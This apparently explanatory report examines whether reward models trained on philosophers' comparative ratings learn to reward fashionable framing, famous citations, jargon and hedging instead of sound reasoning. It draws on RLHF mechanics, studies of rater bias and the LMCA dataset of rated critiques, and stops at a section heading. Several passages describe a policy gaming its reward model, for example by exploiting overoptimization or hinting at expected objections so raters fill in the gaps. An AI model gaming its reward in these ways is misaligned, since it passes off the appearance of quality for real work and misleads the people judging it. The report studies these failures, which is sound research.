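# Reward Models That Learn Philosophical Fashion Instead of Insight

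## How reward models learn from expert judgements, and what can go wrong

A reward model is an AI model that predicts which of two outputs a person would prefer. Developers use its scores to train another model, called the policy. The whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), and it is a standard way to train language models on qualities that nobody can write down as a rule, such as helpfulness or tone. RLHF could in principle teach an AI to do philosophy. Philosophers would compare arguments, a reward model would learn to predict their choices, and the policy would train until its arguments scored well. The worry is that the policy would learn to produce what philosophers like to see, such as the current framing, the expected citation and a careful-sounding tone, without reasoning any better. Researchers have tested only parts of this worry, mostly outside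 philosophy.

### From comparisons to a score

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) breaks RLHF into three steps: train a language model to follow a user's questions, collect human preferences and fit a reward model to them, then optimise the language model against the reward model.

The experts come in at the middle step. A philosopher reads a question and two arguments about it, A and B, and picks the better one. (Some projects ask for marks on a scale, but Lambert reports that training on comparisons is the common practice.) The reward model is usually a language model with a small extra layer that puts out a single number, r, for each text. The Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired contests, turns two such numbers into a probability:

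P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(r(A) − r(B)), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

A score gap of 1 means that the experts should prefer A about 73% of the time. A gap of 0 means 50%, and a gap of 2 means about 88%. Only the gap matters, so adding ten to every score would leave the predictions unchanged. A high score therefore means only that experts should prefer an argument to the others, not that it is good in any absolute sense. As Lambert points out, the chosen answer in such data is often not correct. Both answers could be wrong, and the rater picks the less bad one.

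For each pair, training adjusts the reward model to reduce the loss −log sigmoid(r(chosen) − r(rejected)), where r is the score the model gives an argument. The loss is 0.31 if the model scores the chosen argument 1 point higher than the rejected one, and 1.31 if it scores it 1 point lower. The calculation doesn't include whether either argument is true, so any feature of the text that helps predict the expert's choice will lower the loss, whether it is a valid inference or a well-placed footnote.

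As a hypothetical example, suppose that experts choosing between two equally good arguments pick the one with a famous citation 60% of the time. The score gap that best fits this is log(0.6/0.4), or about 0.4. Suppose three other features of style each add the same amount, so an argument with all four gains 1.6. Suppose also that when both arguments are in plain prose, experts pick a sound one over a flawed one 75% of the time, which is a gap of 1.1. Then, even if no single expert has a strong bias, the flawed argument with all four features outscores the plain sound one by about 0.5, and the reward model predicts that experts will choose it 63% of the time.

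### From a score to a trained policy

Once the reward model exists, developers train the policy to maximise

expected reward − β × KL(policy ‖ starting model)

The second term is a penalty on KL divergence, which measures how far the policy's outputs have moved from those of the starting model. One can estimate it by sampling outputs from the policy and averaging the log-probability the policy gives each output minus the log-probability the starting model gives it. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. Without the penalty, a policy trained only to maximise reward can start repeating text, switching languages or producing nonsense. A larger β keeps the policy closer to the starting model.

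The penalty limits how far the policy moves, but it doesn't depend on whether the policy moves towards better reasoning or more citations. The optimal policy for this objective multiplies the starting model's probability for each output by e^(r/β), then rescales the results to sum to one. In the earlier example, a citation adds about 0.4 to the reward. If the starting model writes the cited and uncited versions of an argument equally often, then with β at 1 the optimal policy writes the cited version 60% of the time, which matches the experts' preference. With β at 0.1, the odds rise to about 58 to 1, so the policy almost always includes a citation that the experts only mildly preferred.

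Another method, best-of-n, takes less compute because it skips the training. It draws n outputs from the model, scores them all with the reward model and keeps the highest-scoring one. The model doesn't change, but the outputs that people see do. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) gives the resulting KL divergence as log n − (n − 1)/n, which is 1.8 nats for 16 drafts and about 10 nats for 60,000. Although the divergence grows only with the logarithm of n, best-of-n can still select strongly for style. If one draft in ten contains the citation and the drafts otherwise score alike, best-of-16 returns a draft with the citation 81% of the time.

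In experiments, Gao and colleagues found that pushing either method far enough can cause overoptimization, where the reward model's score keeps rising while the quality it is meant to measure stalls or falls.

### Why philosophy gets this treatment

In mathematics and programming, developers can often set rewards without relying on human judgement. A program compares the answer with a known one, or runs the code against tests, and sets the reward based on the result. Even when developers want comparisons, they can generate them automatically by pairing a correct solution with an incorrect one.

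Philosophy has no test to run and no proof to check. *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2025) defines a conceptual question as one that has no realistically accessible true answer and no widely accepted method for settling it, but on which people can make progress by considering and debating arguments. The standard examples are questions about ethics, free will and consciousness. Whether a chemical causes cancer may be a hard question, but it is not a conceptual one, because people broadly agree on what would settle it. Many subjects include both kinds of question. In voting theory, mathematicians can prove whether a set of axioms is consistent, but which properties a voting rule ought to have is a conceptual question.

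In *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith suggests that philosophy may be hard to evaluate even compared with other conceptual research. Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes on AI risk, makes a similar complaint in *AI doing philosophy = AI generating hands?*

The best reason to trust expert ratings in philosophy comes from Cooper and colleagues, who hold that arguments are easier to judge than conclusions. Two people who disagree about utilitarianism, the view that the right act is the one that produces the most welfare overall, can still agree about a particular objection to it. If Alice defends the theory only for finite cases, and Bob replies that it breaks down when utilities are infinite, both camps can see that his objection doesn't address her claim. This seems right, and it is why plans such as the one in Forethought's *Can AI do philosophy?*,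 where philosophers evaluate AIs for philosophical competence, aren't obviously misguided. But it shows only that expert ratings contain some information about the reasoning; the ratings can also reflect many other things.

### Fashion cues

A fashion cue is a feature of an argument that raises expert ratings without improving the reasoning. The failure at issue occurs when the policy's score rises and the experts agree that its arguments have improved, but the apparent improvement comes entirely from fashion cues.

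Here is a short argument in plain form.

> It is unfair to blame people for what they could not have avoided. A sleepwalker who knocks over a vase could not have avoided it. So it is unfair to blame the sleepwalker.

And here it is again, dressed up.

> Recent work on responsibility has rightly turned from metaphysics to our practices of holding one another to account. Following Strawson's "Freedom and Resentment", we can say that reactive attitudes are unfitting where an agent lacks regulative control. A sleepwalker who knocks over a vase plausibly lacks such control, at least on one natural reading. It would seem, then, that blame may be out of place here, though much more would need to be said.

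The opening sentence is a fashionable framing that places the author on the side of recent work, and the argument never uses it. The canonical citation is to P. F. Strawson's famous 1962 essay. On the usual reading, Strawson explains excuses by the absence of ill will, so the essay doesn't support the premise it is cited for. "Reactive attitudes" (resentment, gratitude and the like) and "regulative control" (the ability to do otherwise) are in-group jargon, and here they only restate "blame" and "could have avoided it". The strategic hedges ("plausibly", "on one natural reading", "it would seem" and "much more would need to be said") make the conclusion nearly impossible to refute and don't show where the doubt lies.

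The plain and dressed-up versions use the same reasoning, and neither includes a reply to Harry Frankfurt's well-known objection to the first premise. In his kind of example, someone willingly does wrong, but a hidden device would have forced them to do the same thing if they had wavered. They could not have avoided the act, yet blaming them still seems fair.

All four features have honest uses, which makes them hard to police. A framing can change what counts as evidence, for instance by turning a question about whether free will exists into one about when blame is fair. A citation can save the reader work if the argument relies on a result that someone else has established at length. The jargon would be precise in an argument that depended on the difference between regulative control and guidance control (roughly, the ability to steer one's actions by reasons, whether or not one could have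 done otherwise). And a hedge can be calibrated. "The second premise may fail for a man who knew he sleepwalked and left the vase beside the bed" is a better hedge than any in the dressed-up version, because it shows which step is weak and why.

Experts may have good reason to respond to such features. A human author who cites the right essay has probably read it and encountered the obvious objections, so a hurried reader can reasonably treat the citation as weak evidence of quality. That evidence becomes weaker once a policy trains on the ratings, because adding a citation takes no effort and raises the reward by 0.4 every time.

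### Model error and rater error

Two quite different things can go wrong between an argument and its score. Let q be the quality of the reasoning, e the rating that the experts would give on reflection, and r the reward model's score, with all three on one scale. Then

r − q = (r − e) + (e − q)

Model error, r − e, is the difference between the reward model's score, r, and the score its experts would give on reflection, e. Rater error, e − q, is the difference between that expert score and the quality of the reasoning, q. If the reward model learns from a careless rating that an expert would take back after a second look, the result counts as model error, because the experts don't stand by what the model learned.

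Developers can look for model error by giving the philosophers plenty of time to rate the policy's highest-scoring arguments, then checking whether they agree with the reward model's scores. Cooper and colleagues did something close to this with their own ratings. They spent hours discussing their disagreements, revised their ratings, and used the average of the final ratings as an approximation of the truth. That average is a sensible gold standard, meaning the better measure against which an experiment checks a reward model, but it can't reveal a taste that all the raters share.

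Human labels are expensive, so Gao and colleagues used one large reward model in place of human raters and trained smaller reward models on its choices. They treated the large model's judgements as correct by definition, which ruled out rater error and meant that every shortfall they measured was an error in the smaller models. This was reasonable for what they wanted to study, but a reward model with none of these errors would still reproduce any preference its raters had for fashionable philosophy.

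Reward models learn philosophical fashion mainly through rater error. A philosopher who prefers an argument dressed up in fashionable terms will probably still prefer it a few days later, and may by then have found better reasons for the preference. Hiring more philosophers with the same training averages out their individual quirks but keeps the taste they share. Collecting more comparisons makes the problem worse in one respect, because the reward model then fits that taste more closely.

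Model error can still be part of the problem. Cooper and colleagues suspect that a model could do well on their data by picking up on writing style, because the long critiques they wrote themselves are almost always strong. A reward model that learned this shortcut would reward a style that the experts never meant to endorse. A reward model can also extrapolate too far. One trained on arguments with one or two citations might give a still higher score to an argument with thirty, half of them invented, which the experts would reject. Lambert lists hedging among the common signs of overoptimization in early chat models, and this looks like the same kind of error. Developers can catch these cases by asking the raters to check the model's scores.

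Tastes that raters share are harder to correct. Lambert warns that biases in preference data pass easily to the final model. Developers can detect and reduce some of these fairly easily, such as wordiness and heavy formatting. Lambert separates these from sycophancy, the tendency to flatter users or agree with what they already believe, which reflects something in the raters that labelling instructions often don't mention. Philosophical fashion looks more like sycophancy than like wordiness, and it is probably worse in one way, because a fashionable answer to a philosophical question can't be checked against the facts as a flattering answer to a factual question can.

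To find rater error, a researcher has to change what the experts are asked. One group could rate the plain sleepwalker argument and a similar group the dressed-up version. The reasoning is the same in both, so a reliable difference between the two sets of ratings means that at least one set is inaccurate. The researcher can conclude this without knowing whether the sleepwalker deserves blame. The comparison measures how much the cue changes the ratings, but it doesn't show which set is closer to the truth or how good the argument is.

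## Evidence that expert readers reward jargon, famous names and technical display

A reward model can learn from expert ratings to favor fashionable prose only if the experts give such prose higher marks. Psychologists and economists have run several experiments similar to the sleepwalker comparison. Most participants weren't philosophers, and the texts mostly reported or explained empirical findings, so applying the results to philosophy takes some care.

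### A meaningless equation

In *The nonsense math effect*, Eriksson (2012) tested whether researchers give a paper extra credit for mathematics that makes no sense. The readers were 200 American users of Mechanical Turk, an online market for small paid tasks, who all reported having a postgraduate degree. Each read two abstracts from well-cited papers, one about food-sharing among islanders in the Torres Strait and one about how a criminal record affects job applications, and rated the quality of the research from 0 to 100.

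Eriksson added a sentence to the end of one of two abstracts, chosen at random. The sentence, taken from a paper on reaction times, mentioned a mathematical model of "sequential effects" and gave an equation whose symbols corresponded to nothing in either abstract.

The abstract with the equation scored 4.7 points higher on average, but the gain depended heavily on what the readers had studied.

| Field of degree | Readers | Average gain from the equation |
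|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, science, technology | 69 | −1.3 |
| Medicine | 16 | +3.0 |
| Humanities, social science | 84 | +6.6 |
| Other, such as education | 31 | +13.9 |

Only the last two gains are statistically significant. Individual readers varied a lot (the standard deviation in the humanities and social science group was 21 points), so 6.6 points is a modest gain. If the differences roughly follow a normal curve, a reader from that group would rate the abstract with the equation higher about 62% of the time. That is a score gap of 0.5 in the Bradley–Terry model, so the gap of 0.4 for a famous citation in the earlier hypothetical example was reasonable.

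Experience of reading research didn't weaken the effect, which was at least as strong among people who had read more than 100 research reports as among those who had read between 10 and 100. Training in mathematics may have protected the science graduates, though Eriksson points out that the experiment didn't test this and the groups could differ in some other way.

These readers were very different from a panel of philosophers. Only 12% had a doctorate, Eriksson grouped philosophers with everyone else in the humanities and social sciences, and readers were paid 50 cents for about five minutes' work. Readers with more time, like the raters in the dataset from Cooper and colleagues, might well remove the extra points, so part of the effect may be model error rather than rater error.

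### Irrelevant neuroscience, and whether expertise helps

In *The seductive allure of neuroscience explanations*, Weisberg, Keil and colleagues (2008) gave ordinary adults, students taking a neuroscience course and neuroscience experts short descriptions of psychological phenomena, each followed by an explanation. Some explanations were good, and others were bad, mostly restating the phenomenon. Half of the good explanations and half of the bad ones also included a remark about the brain that didn't affect the logic.

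All three groups preferred the good explanations to the bad ones, so they weren't judging on style alone. But the ordinary adults and the students also found explanations more satisfying when they included the irrelevant neuroscience, which raised the ratings of the bad explanations most. This matters for a reward model because a cue that raises the ratings of bad arguments more than those of good ones narrows the gap between them. The ratings then contain less information about quality in the cases where a policy could use the cue to hide a weakness.

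*The seductive allure is a reductive allure* (Hopkins, Weisberg and Taylor, 2016) found the effect across several sciences, not just neuroscience, whenever an explanation referred to smaller parts or more basic processes, even irrelevant ones.

The best counterevidence comes from the neuroscience experts in the 2008 study. As Eriksson summarises the result, they found the explanations no more satisfying with the irrelevant neuroscience, and sometimes less so, even though the vocabulary came from their own field. This counts against the simplest version of the worry, in which specialists reward any text that sounds like their own work. It also suggests a simple precaution, having philosophers rate only arguments in their own specialism. An ethicist marking a paper in formal epistemology (the study of rational belief using probability and logic) may be no better placed than Eriksson's humanities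 readers.

The students' results are less reassuring, because they knew more neuroscience than the ordinary adults and were still fooled. A little training may be enough to recognise technical terms but not to notice when they add nothing.

Philosophical expertise may protect less well than expertise in neuroscience does. A neuroscientist can see that a brain region is irrelevant to an explanation because the field largely agrees on what such facts can show. Philosophers often disagree about whether a framing or a distinction is relevant to a question. In the sleepwalker example, some specialists would see the turn from metaphysics to practices of blame as unnecessary background, while others, most likely those who work within that framing, would see it as the main point. So expertise should protect well against technical display borrowed from other fields, such as an irrelevant equation,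 but less well against the fashions of the expert's own subfield. Neither Eriksson nor Weisberg and colleagues tested fashions within an expert's own subfield.

### Famous authors

Fame is easier to test because an experimenter can change the name on a paper without changing the rest of the text. Peters and Ceci (1982) took 12 published articles by psychologists from prestigious American departments, replaced the names and institutions with invented ones, and resubmitted the articles to the journals that had published them. Editors and referees recognized three as resubmissions and rejected eight of the other nine.

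This evidence is weaker than it looks because the study had no control group. The journals rejected most of what they received, and referees often disagree, so some of the articles might have been rejected on resubmission even under their real authors' names.

In *Nobel and novice*, Huber and colleagues (2022) invited more than 3,300 researchers to review a finance paper written jointly by a Nobel laureate and a little-known research associate. Referees saw only the laureate's name, only the associate's name, or no name. Of those who saw the laureate's name, 23% recommended rejection, compared with 48% of those who saw no name and 65% of those who saw the associate's. The referees were qualified and the reviewing task was real, so this result is harder to dismiss than one from a five-minute online survey.

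One defence of the referees is that who wrote a text is evidence about its worth, even when the words are identical. *A Meta-Epistemological Reason for Rejecting AI-Written Philosophy* (2026), a guest post on the philosophy news site Daily Nous, argues that a reader can't check everything, so it helps to know that an expert thought the view worth writing down. This is a fair point about how to choose what to read. It is a weaker defence of a referee, whose job is to assess the paper itself, and weaker still for someone supplying training data, because a reward model needs to learn which arguments are good rather than which authors usually produce good ones.

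Developers can remove authors' names before anyone rates a text, but they can't easily remove signs of prestige in the text itself, such as an opening that cites Strawson or a term that only people from certain departments use. Huber and colleagues varied a paper's author but not the authors it cited, so their result only indirectly supports the idea that name-dropping raises marks. A direct test would give referees two versions of the same argument that differ only in whether they cite a famous or an unknown philosopher for a premise.

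### Why obscurity can pass for depth

In *The Guru effect* (2010), the anthropologist and philosopher Dan Sperber proposes an explanation of how trust in an author can make difficult prose seem deep. People ordinarily assume that a speaker means to say something worth hearing. When a passage makes no sense, readers blame an unknown author and move on, but if they trust the author, they blame themselves and keep trying. When they eventually arrive at a partial interpretation, they take the difficulty as a sign of depth, reasoning that such an author wouldn't have demanded so much effort for a trivial point.

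Sperber argues that admiration for an author can reinforce itself across a community. Each admirer treats other people's admiration as further evidence, although those people may be relying on the same inference. The author's reputation can then grow far beyond what any reader has understood, without anyone being dishonest.

Sperber argued for the guru effect but didn't test it with an experiment. The best-known case in its favour is the physicist Alan Sokal's 1996 hoax, in which the editors of the journal *Social Text* accepted a paper he had deliberately written as nonsense. One hoax shows that editors can accept nonsense but not how often they do. Eriksson mentions the guru effect as a possible explanation of the mathematics result, alongside the possibility that people hold mathematics and neuroscience in special awe. Awe specific to science shouldn't distort judgments of most philosophical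 prose, but if people tend to admire whatever they can't follow, judgments of philosophy are very vulnerable to that bias.

In Sperber's account, the effect depends on trust in the author, so it should weaken when raters don't know who wrote the text. Some of it might remain if the vocabulary marks the author as an insider. A rater who sees "regulative control" used without explanation could take it as a sign that the author knows the literature, and fill in the missing step. A reward model trained on that rating would then give credit for a step that isn't in the text.

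Some difficult writing is worth the effort, as generations of readers have found with Kant. A rule that marks down obscurity would therefore also make mistakes, and it isn't foolish for a rater to give a difficult text the benefit of the doubt.

### What citation counts can show

Philosophers' attention is concentrated. In *A Co-Citation Network for Philosophy* (2013), the sociologist Kieran Healy collected the works cited in about 2,200 articles that four leading philosophy journals published between 1993 and 2013. In a follow-up analysis of the 500 or so most-cited works, he found that David Lewis alone had written about 6% of them, while all women together had written less than 4%.

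Weinberg (2026), in *New Philosophy Journal Rankings by Citations in SEP in IEP*, describes a newer count, in which the Warsaw philosopher Tadeusz Ciecierski ranked journals by how often two online encyclopedias of philosophy cite their papers. A paper counts once for each entry that cites it, however many times the entry mentions it. Ciecierski ran separate counts for papers published since 1900, since 1945 and since 1990, so readers can compare a journal's historical standing with its more recent one. The ranking leaves out books and chapters, including Saul Kripke's *Naming and Necessity*, one of the most influential works in the field. Ciecierski warns that citation counts aren't a complete measure of scholarly value. The philosopher Nat Hansen recalculated one version to adjust for the number of articles each journal publishes, and remarked that many small decisions affect the result.

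Neither count can separate fashion from merit. Philosophers would cite Lewis's work heavily if it were much better than nearly everyone else's. But the counts could look much the same if it were only somewhat better and each citation made the next more likely, because authors cite what they have seen cited and referees ask for the usual references. Authors also cite work to attack it, so a high count doesn't show approval.

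Changes over time are hard to interpret for the same reason. Ordinary-language philosophy, which treated many philosophical problems as confusions about everyday words, dominated philosophy at Oxford in the 1950s and lost its influence within a generation. A citation count could track that decline but couldn't show whether philosophers had found the approach mistaken or had just grown tired of it.

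The counts show that name-dropping would be easy to learn. If a short list of works accounts for a large share of the references, a policy can learn whom to cite in a debate without understanding it. Experiments like those above would be needed to test whether the citation earns higher marks.

### How philosophers judge AI-written philosophy

The evidence closest to the proposed training scheme comes from philosophers who have read language models' output, and their stated preferences don't fit the stereotype very well. Ye, Moore and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models as Critical Thinking Tools*, interviewed 21 professional philosophers at 14 American departments, and those with little experience of language models tried GPT-4 during the interview. The philosophers called the models "bland" and "cowardly". They complained that the models surveyed all sides without taking one and, when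 challenged, produced corrections that sounded convincing but didn't address the problem.

If philosophers graded by the standards these ones described, a reward model trained on their grades would learn to penalise at least one kind of hedging. This is a reason not to assume in advance which features are fashion cues. But the hedging they criticised was refusing to take a position, which isn't quite the same as the hedging in the sleepwalker example, where the author does reach a conclusion. People's marks also don't always match what they say they value.

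*Can Intelligent User Interfaces Engage in Philosophical Discussions?* (Meng, Ye and colleagues, 2025), a three-year study of 16 philosophy scholars and students, found a mismatch of this sort. The group initially included four professors and three undergraduates. Each year the participants proposed questions they thought would best distinguish a human from an AI. Eleven philosophy professors outside the group each answered one randomly assigned question, and an OpenAI model answered all of them. The participants then marked the answers from 1 to 5, using criteria they had drawn up together, without knowing who or what had written them.

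| Year | Model | Average mark, AI | Average mark, professors | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | GPT-3.5 | 2.85 | 3.45 | −0.60 |
| 2024 | GPT-4 | 3.75 | 3.82 | −0.07 |
| 2025 | GPT-4.5 | 4.35 | 3.91 | +0.44 |

By 2025 the AI led on all six criteria. Its lead was largest on coherence (4.7 against 4.0) and smallest on originality (3.8 against 3.6). On philosophical depth it scored 4.1 against 3.7.

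Over the same period, the participants gave the AI's answers higher blind marks but became more sceptical of AI in interviews. One said that the AI always works within a given framework and never questions it. Weinberg (2026), in *A Failure of Expectation Calibration*, quotes the later published version of the study, in which the researchers write that participants "sharpened the boundaries they drew" around genuinely philosophical thinking.

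Weinberg suggests that the participants may have been defensively changing their standards. Meng and colleagues suggest, more charitably, that the study made participants think harder about what they value in philosophy, such as lived experience and a willingness to question one's own concepts. They also suspect that the marking criteria missed some of these values, and that the AI was good at imitating the form of profound writing without the substance. If they are right, the result is close to the failure this report describes, since a reward model would be trained on the marks and not on the interviews. But the AI's answers may simply have been better, and the participants may have marked them fairly when they didn't know the source. Choosing between these explanations would take an independent check of the arguments, which the study didn't include.

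The mismatch also makes it harder to say what experts would think "on reflection". Participants had time to reflect in the interviews but knew they were talking about AI, while the marking hid the source but may have involved less reflection. An expert's considered view of an argument should probably come from slow, blind marking, which neither half of the study quite provides.

The result is weaker evidence that AI outperforms philosophers than the averages suggest. The professors answered questions that may have fallen outside their specialisms, and each participant was paid only 40 yuan a year (under $6), so they had little reason to polish their answers. Their average rose by 0.46 over the three years even though the same eleven people answered, which hints that the questions became easier or the marking more lenient. By 2025 only 12 or 14 of the 16 markers remained (the text and the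 table give different numbers), and the researchers report no measure of uncertainty for the averages.

Readers who recognise AI prose may penalise its style rather than reward it. Strohmaier (2026), in *AI for Philosophy*, recalls a painful experience reviewing a computer science paper full of semicolons and dashes, which inflated negligible details and pushed important ones into appendices. Some of that complaint is about substance, but a dislike of dashes is a matter of taste. It could lead readers to give sound arguments lower marks because they sound machine-written. A policy trained on such marks would learn to hide the style, whether or not its arguments improved.

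In Daily Nous' *How Much AI-Generated Text Is In Today's Philosophy Journals?* (2026), the philosopher Max Noichl estimates that 12% of the philosophy published in 2026 involved some AI assistance, though the figure depends on the detection software and the false-positive rate one accepts. Referees therefore accept some AI-assisted work, but the estimate doesn't show that they prefer it. *Coordinating the Philosophy Profession's Response to the Use of AI in Research* (Weinberg, 2026) mentions referee reports written by AI, so a developer who treated journal verdicts as expert ratings might be training partly on other models' output.

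*AI Philosophy Competition* (Goodsell and Thornley, 2026) invites essays on any philosophical topic by 31 October 2026, with $11,000 in prizes and a panel of judges that includes David Chalmers and Hilary Greaves. Every essay must be primarily AI-generated and come with a report on how the entrant produced it. The results could show what sort of AI philosophy experienced philosophers admire, but they can't provide a blind comparison with human work because the judges know that AI wrote most of what they are reading.

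The choice of judges may affect the answer. Leiter Reports' *AI Philosophy Competition* (2026) calls the panel good but skewed towards fairly technical areas, where language models might be expected to do better. If Eriksson's result carries over, judges with technical training are well suited to spotting an essay whose formulas add nothing to its argument. But they may also be more inclined than other philosophers to think that a question deserves formal treatment. The organisers plan to announce the results at the end of January 2027.

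## Expert ratings of philosophical arguments, and a judge trained on them

Essay prizes and blind marking produce at most a few hundred marks on whole answers, which is very little data for training a reward model. The nearest thing to real training data for philosophy is LMCA (Language Model Conceptual Argumentation), a dataset of expert-rated arguments from Cooper and colleagues. In August 2026 researchers published a judge trained on it to predict the experts' ratings. They haven't yet taken the remaining step of training a policy to score well with the judge.

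### Positions, critiques and ratings

Each item in LMCA begins with a position, a text that makes a claim and usually argues for it. Cooper and colleagues took most of the positions from books, magazines, blogs and online forums, on topics including ethics, the philosophy of mind, decision theory and AI safety. Each position has one or more critiques, and the experts rate only these, so they usually don't have to decide whether the position is true.

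This follows from the premise that arguments are easier to judge than conclusions. As evidence, the researchers point out that philosophers have settled few of their big debates, yet both sides often agree on which arguments are important, and textbooks mostly teach those arguments. Philosophers would also agree if they had all just read the same textbooks, so this evidence is fairly weak and the ratings themselves are a better test.

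The dataset has grown since the 2025 paper. Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2026), in *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index*, describe the larger version.

| | 2025 paper | August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Positions | 442 | 560 |
| Rated critiques | 951 | 1,461 |
| Expert ratings | 1,458 | 2,140 |
| Critiques rated by Emery Cooper | 946 | 1,445 |

Language models wrote about half of the critiques in the 2025 version. The researchers generated many critiques, had their best LLM judges rate them, and selected ones that the judges disagreed about, plus some that the judges rated highly, rightly or wrongly. So some of the bad model-written critiques are in the dataset because an LLM judge had overrated them.

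A rating takes 5 to 15 minutes on average when the texts are short, so these experts read more carefully than Eriksson's online readers did. Except in some early ratings, the experts didn't see where a critique came from, but they could often tell when a language model had written it.

### What earns a high rating

Raters give each critique seven marks between 0 and 1.

| Dimension | What the rater assesses |
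|---|---|
| Centrality | How much the position depends on the claims under attack |
| Strength | How far the critique refutes those claims |
| Correctness | What share of the critique's statements is true |
| Clarity | Whether a careful reader can pin down what it means |
| Dead weight | How much of it contributes nothing |
| Single issue | Whether it sticks to one objection |
| Overall | How good it is, all things considered |

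Strength times centrality gives the share of the position that the critique refutes. To get the overall mark, the rater starts from that product and adjusts it for insight, clarity, errors and padding. Good writing might raise a middling critique from 0.5 to 0.6, while a perfect refutation with a lot of padding and mistakes might get only 0.5.

Several of the rules ignore or penalize fashion cues. A confident tone adds nothing to a critique's strength, and neither does an appeal to authority, so a critique of dualism that only reports what most philosophers think gets a 0. A complaint that the position ignores "nuanced complexities" counts as dead weight unless the critique explains which ones and why they matter. Under these rules, the dressed-up sleepwalker argument should gain nothing from citing Strawson and should lose a little for its remark that much more would need to be said.

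Hedging could still raise a critique's mark for correctness. The claim that a premise may be false is more likely to be true than the claim that it is false, and the critique is equally strong either way. The gain in the overall mark should be small, since that mark depends mainly on how much the critique refutes.

Fashion has more room to affect ratings through the raters' background knowledge. One argument claims that choosing a deaf embryo in IVF is morally similar to deafening a newborn baby. A critique appeals to person-affecting views, on which, roughly, an act is bad only if it is worse for some particular person, and the deaf child would otherwise not have existed. Many people find such views compelling, but philosophers have raised serious objections to them. A rater could mark the critique at face value or with those objections in mind. Cooper and colleagues tried to strike a balance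 but didn't always agree on where it lay. A rater whose colleagues all regard person-affecting views as refuted would probably give a lower mark than one whose colleagues defend them, and both could be following the rubric.

A related problem is that a vague critique sometimes only hints at a good objection the rater already knows, and the rater has to decide whether the text really makes it. The researchers found this especially common with language models, which would occasionally make a correct point and then show in the next few sentences that they hadn't understood it. A policy could exploit this by mentioning the objection experts expect and leaving them to fill in the rest, as Sperber's trusting readers do for a guru.

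### Aunt Dahlia's beliefs

Many philosophers hold that you can't derive an "ought" from an "is", meaning that factual premises alone can't establish a moral conclusion. One position in LMCA is an attempt at such a derivation, using an argument about characters from P. G. Wodehouse's comic novels.

1. Aunt Dahlia believes that Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline.
2. Everything that Aunt Dahlia believes is true.
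3. So Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline.

The conclusion follows from the premises. The first premise is about what someone believes and the second is about whether her beliefs are true, so both look factual, but the conclusion is moral.

The objection in one critique is that the first premise already contains an "ought". Three raters gave the critique overall marks of 0, 0 and 0.05. But they all gave it full marks for clarity and centrality, because the objection is easy to understand and the argument would fail if the objection were right.

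But it isn't right, because the first premise is only that Aunt Dahlia has this belief about Bertie, not that the belief is true. Someone who thinks there are no moral truths can accept that premise, just as a geologist can agree that a child believes the moon is made of cheese.

The raters gave scores of 0.95, 1 and 1 to another critique with almost the same complaint about the second premise. For the argument to work, "everything that Aunt Dahlia believes" has to include her moral beliefs. The second premise then implies that if she believes someone ought to do something, they ought to do it, which is a moral claim.

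Cooper and colleagues asked Claude Opus 4, an Anthropic model from 2025, to rate the first of these critiques, and it gave an overall mark of 0.9. The model noted in its written reasoning that the first premise describes a belief, but then wrote that the premise contains a hidden moral claim anyway and called this a "well-known fallacy".

The mistake is easy to make because the word "ought" appears in the first premise, and looking for a hidden moral premise is a standard way to answer arguments of this kind. The bad critique has the form of that standard answer, and many philosophers would agree with its verdict that the argument fails, but it picks the wrong premise. A judge that rated critiques by their resemblance to familiar good objections would very likely rate this one highly.

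It is hard to tell from one example whether that is what happened inside Opus 4. The researchers present it as one of the model's largest errors on the dataset, and as fairly typical of cases where a model gives a wrong answer after little reasoning. They found that adding worked examples to the prompt made models reason more thoroughly and prevented some of these failures. The example also counts in the experts' favour, because all three rejected an objection that only sounded right, for a reason anyone can check.

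Their near-perfect marks for the other critique are easier to dispute. Suppose Aunt Dahlia had beliefs only about the weather. Then the second premise could be true even if there were no moral truths. So a defender could reply that neither premise is moral by itself and that the "ought" comes only from combining them, which is what a derivation is supposed to do. Whether this reply works depends on what makes a premise moral, which is a conceptual question. A judge trained on these marks would learn to treat the critique as a complete refutation.

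### How far the raters agree

To measure agreement, four raters independently marked the same 52 critiques, and two more marked some of them. The raters then discussed their disagreements for seven or eight hours over two meetings, with some further discussion in writing. They were told to change a mark only in response to an argument, not just because others disagreed.

Cooper and colleagues compared each person's marks with the average of everyone's final marks. The distances below are roughly the average gaps between the two on a 0-to-1 scale, with the overall mark given half the weight.

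| Marks | Distance from the final average |
|---|---|
| Individual raters, before discussion | 0.081 to 0.127 |
| Individual raters, after discussion | 0.058 to 0.069 |
| GPT-5, the best model at the time | 0.169 |

Before the eight hours of discussion, and before seeing anyone else's marks, Cooper rechecked most of her own, with ratings from the best LLM judges available for comparison. This alone reduced her distance from the final average from 0.123 to 0.077, before discussion could have worn her down. Her own marks are part of that average, but no more than a quarter of it. So for her at least, much of the early disagreement seems to have come from haste, and a second look fixed it. Cooper felt that the rechecking had helped much more than the LLM ratings had.

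The table makes the human raters look slightly better than they were, since each of them contributed to the average and GPT-5 didn't. Comparing two people directly avoids this. On the 209 critiques that both Cooper and Caspar Oesterheld rated, Oesterheld's marks differed from Cooper's first marks by 0.139, and GPT-5's by 0.208.

Three large disagreements remained after the discussion. One was about how to interpret a text, and another was about an intuition. The second involved the position that poverty doesn't reduce people's freedom, because only interference by others can do that. The critique was that this would oddly make someone born without legs free to walk, but not someone whose government removed their legs just after birth. The overall marks ranged from 0.35 to 0.78. As the researchers acknowledge, how compelling people find such an example often depends on which conclusion they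 already accept, so rating arguments doesn't entirely avoid the problem of rating conclusions.

The third was about a proposal to make every residential district match the country's ethnic proportions, by relocating households if necessary. A critique objected that people have a right to choose where they live. Raters gave it marks from 0.13 to 0.70 because they disagreed about whether the objection was already "priced in", meaning that anyone who made the proposal would obviously have known about it. The rubric gives little credit for such points, which seems sensible but makes the mark depend on what the rater thinks everybody knows.

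The raters also largely agreed on how strong one critique was, even though they held opposite views on whether its conclusion was correct. That is what should happen if arguments are easier to judge than conclusions, but this is only one example.

### One rater and one circle

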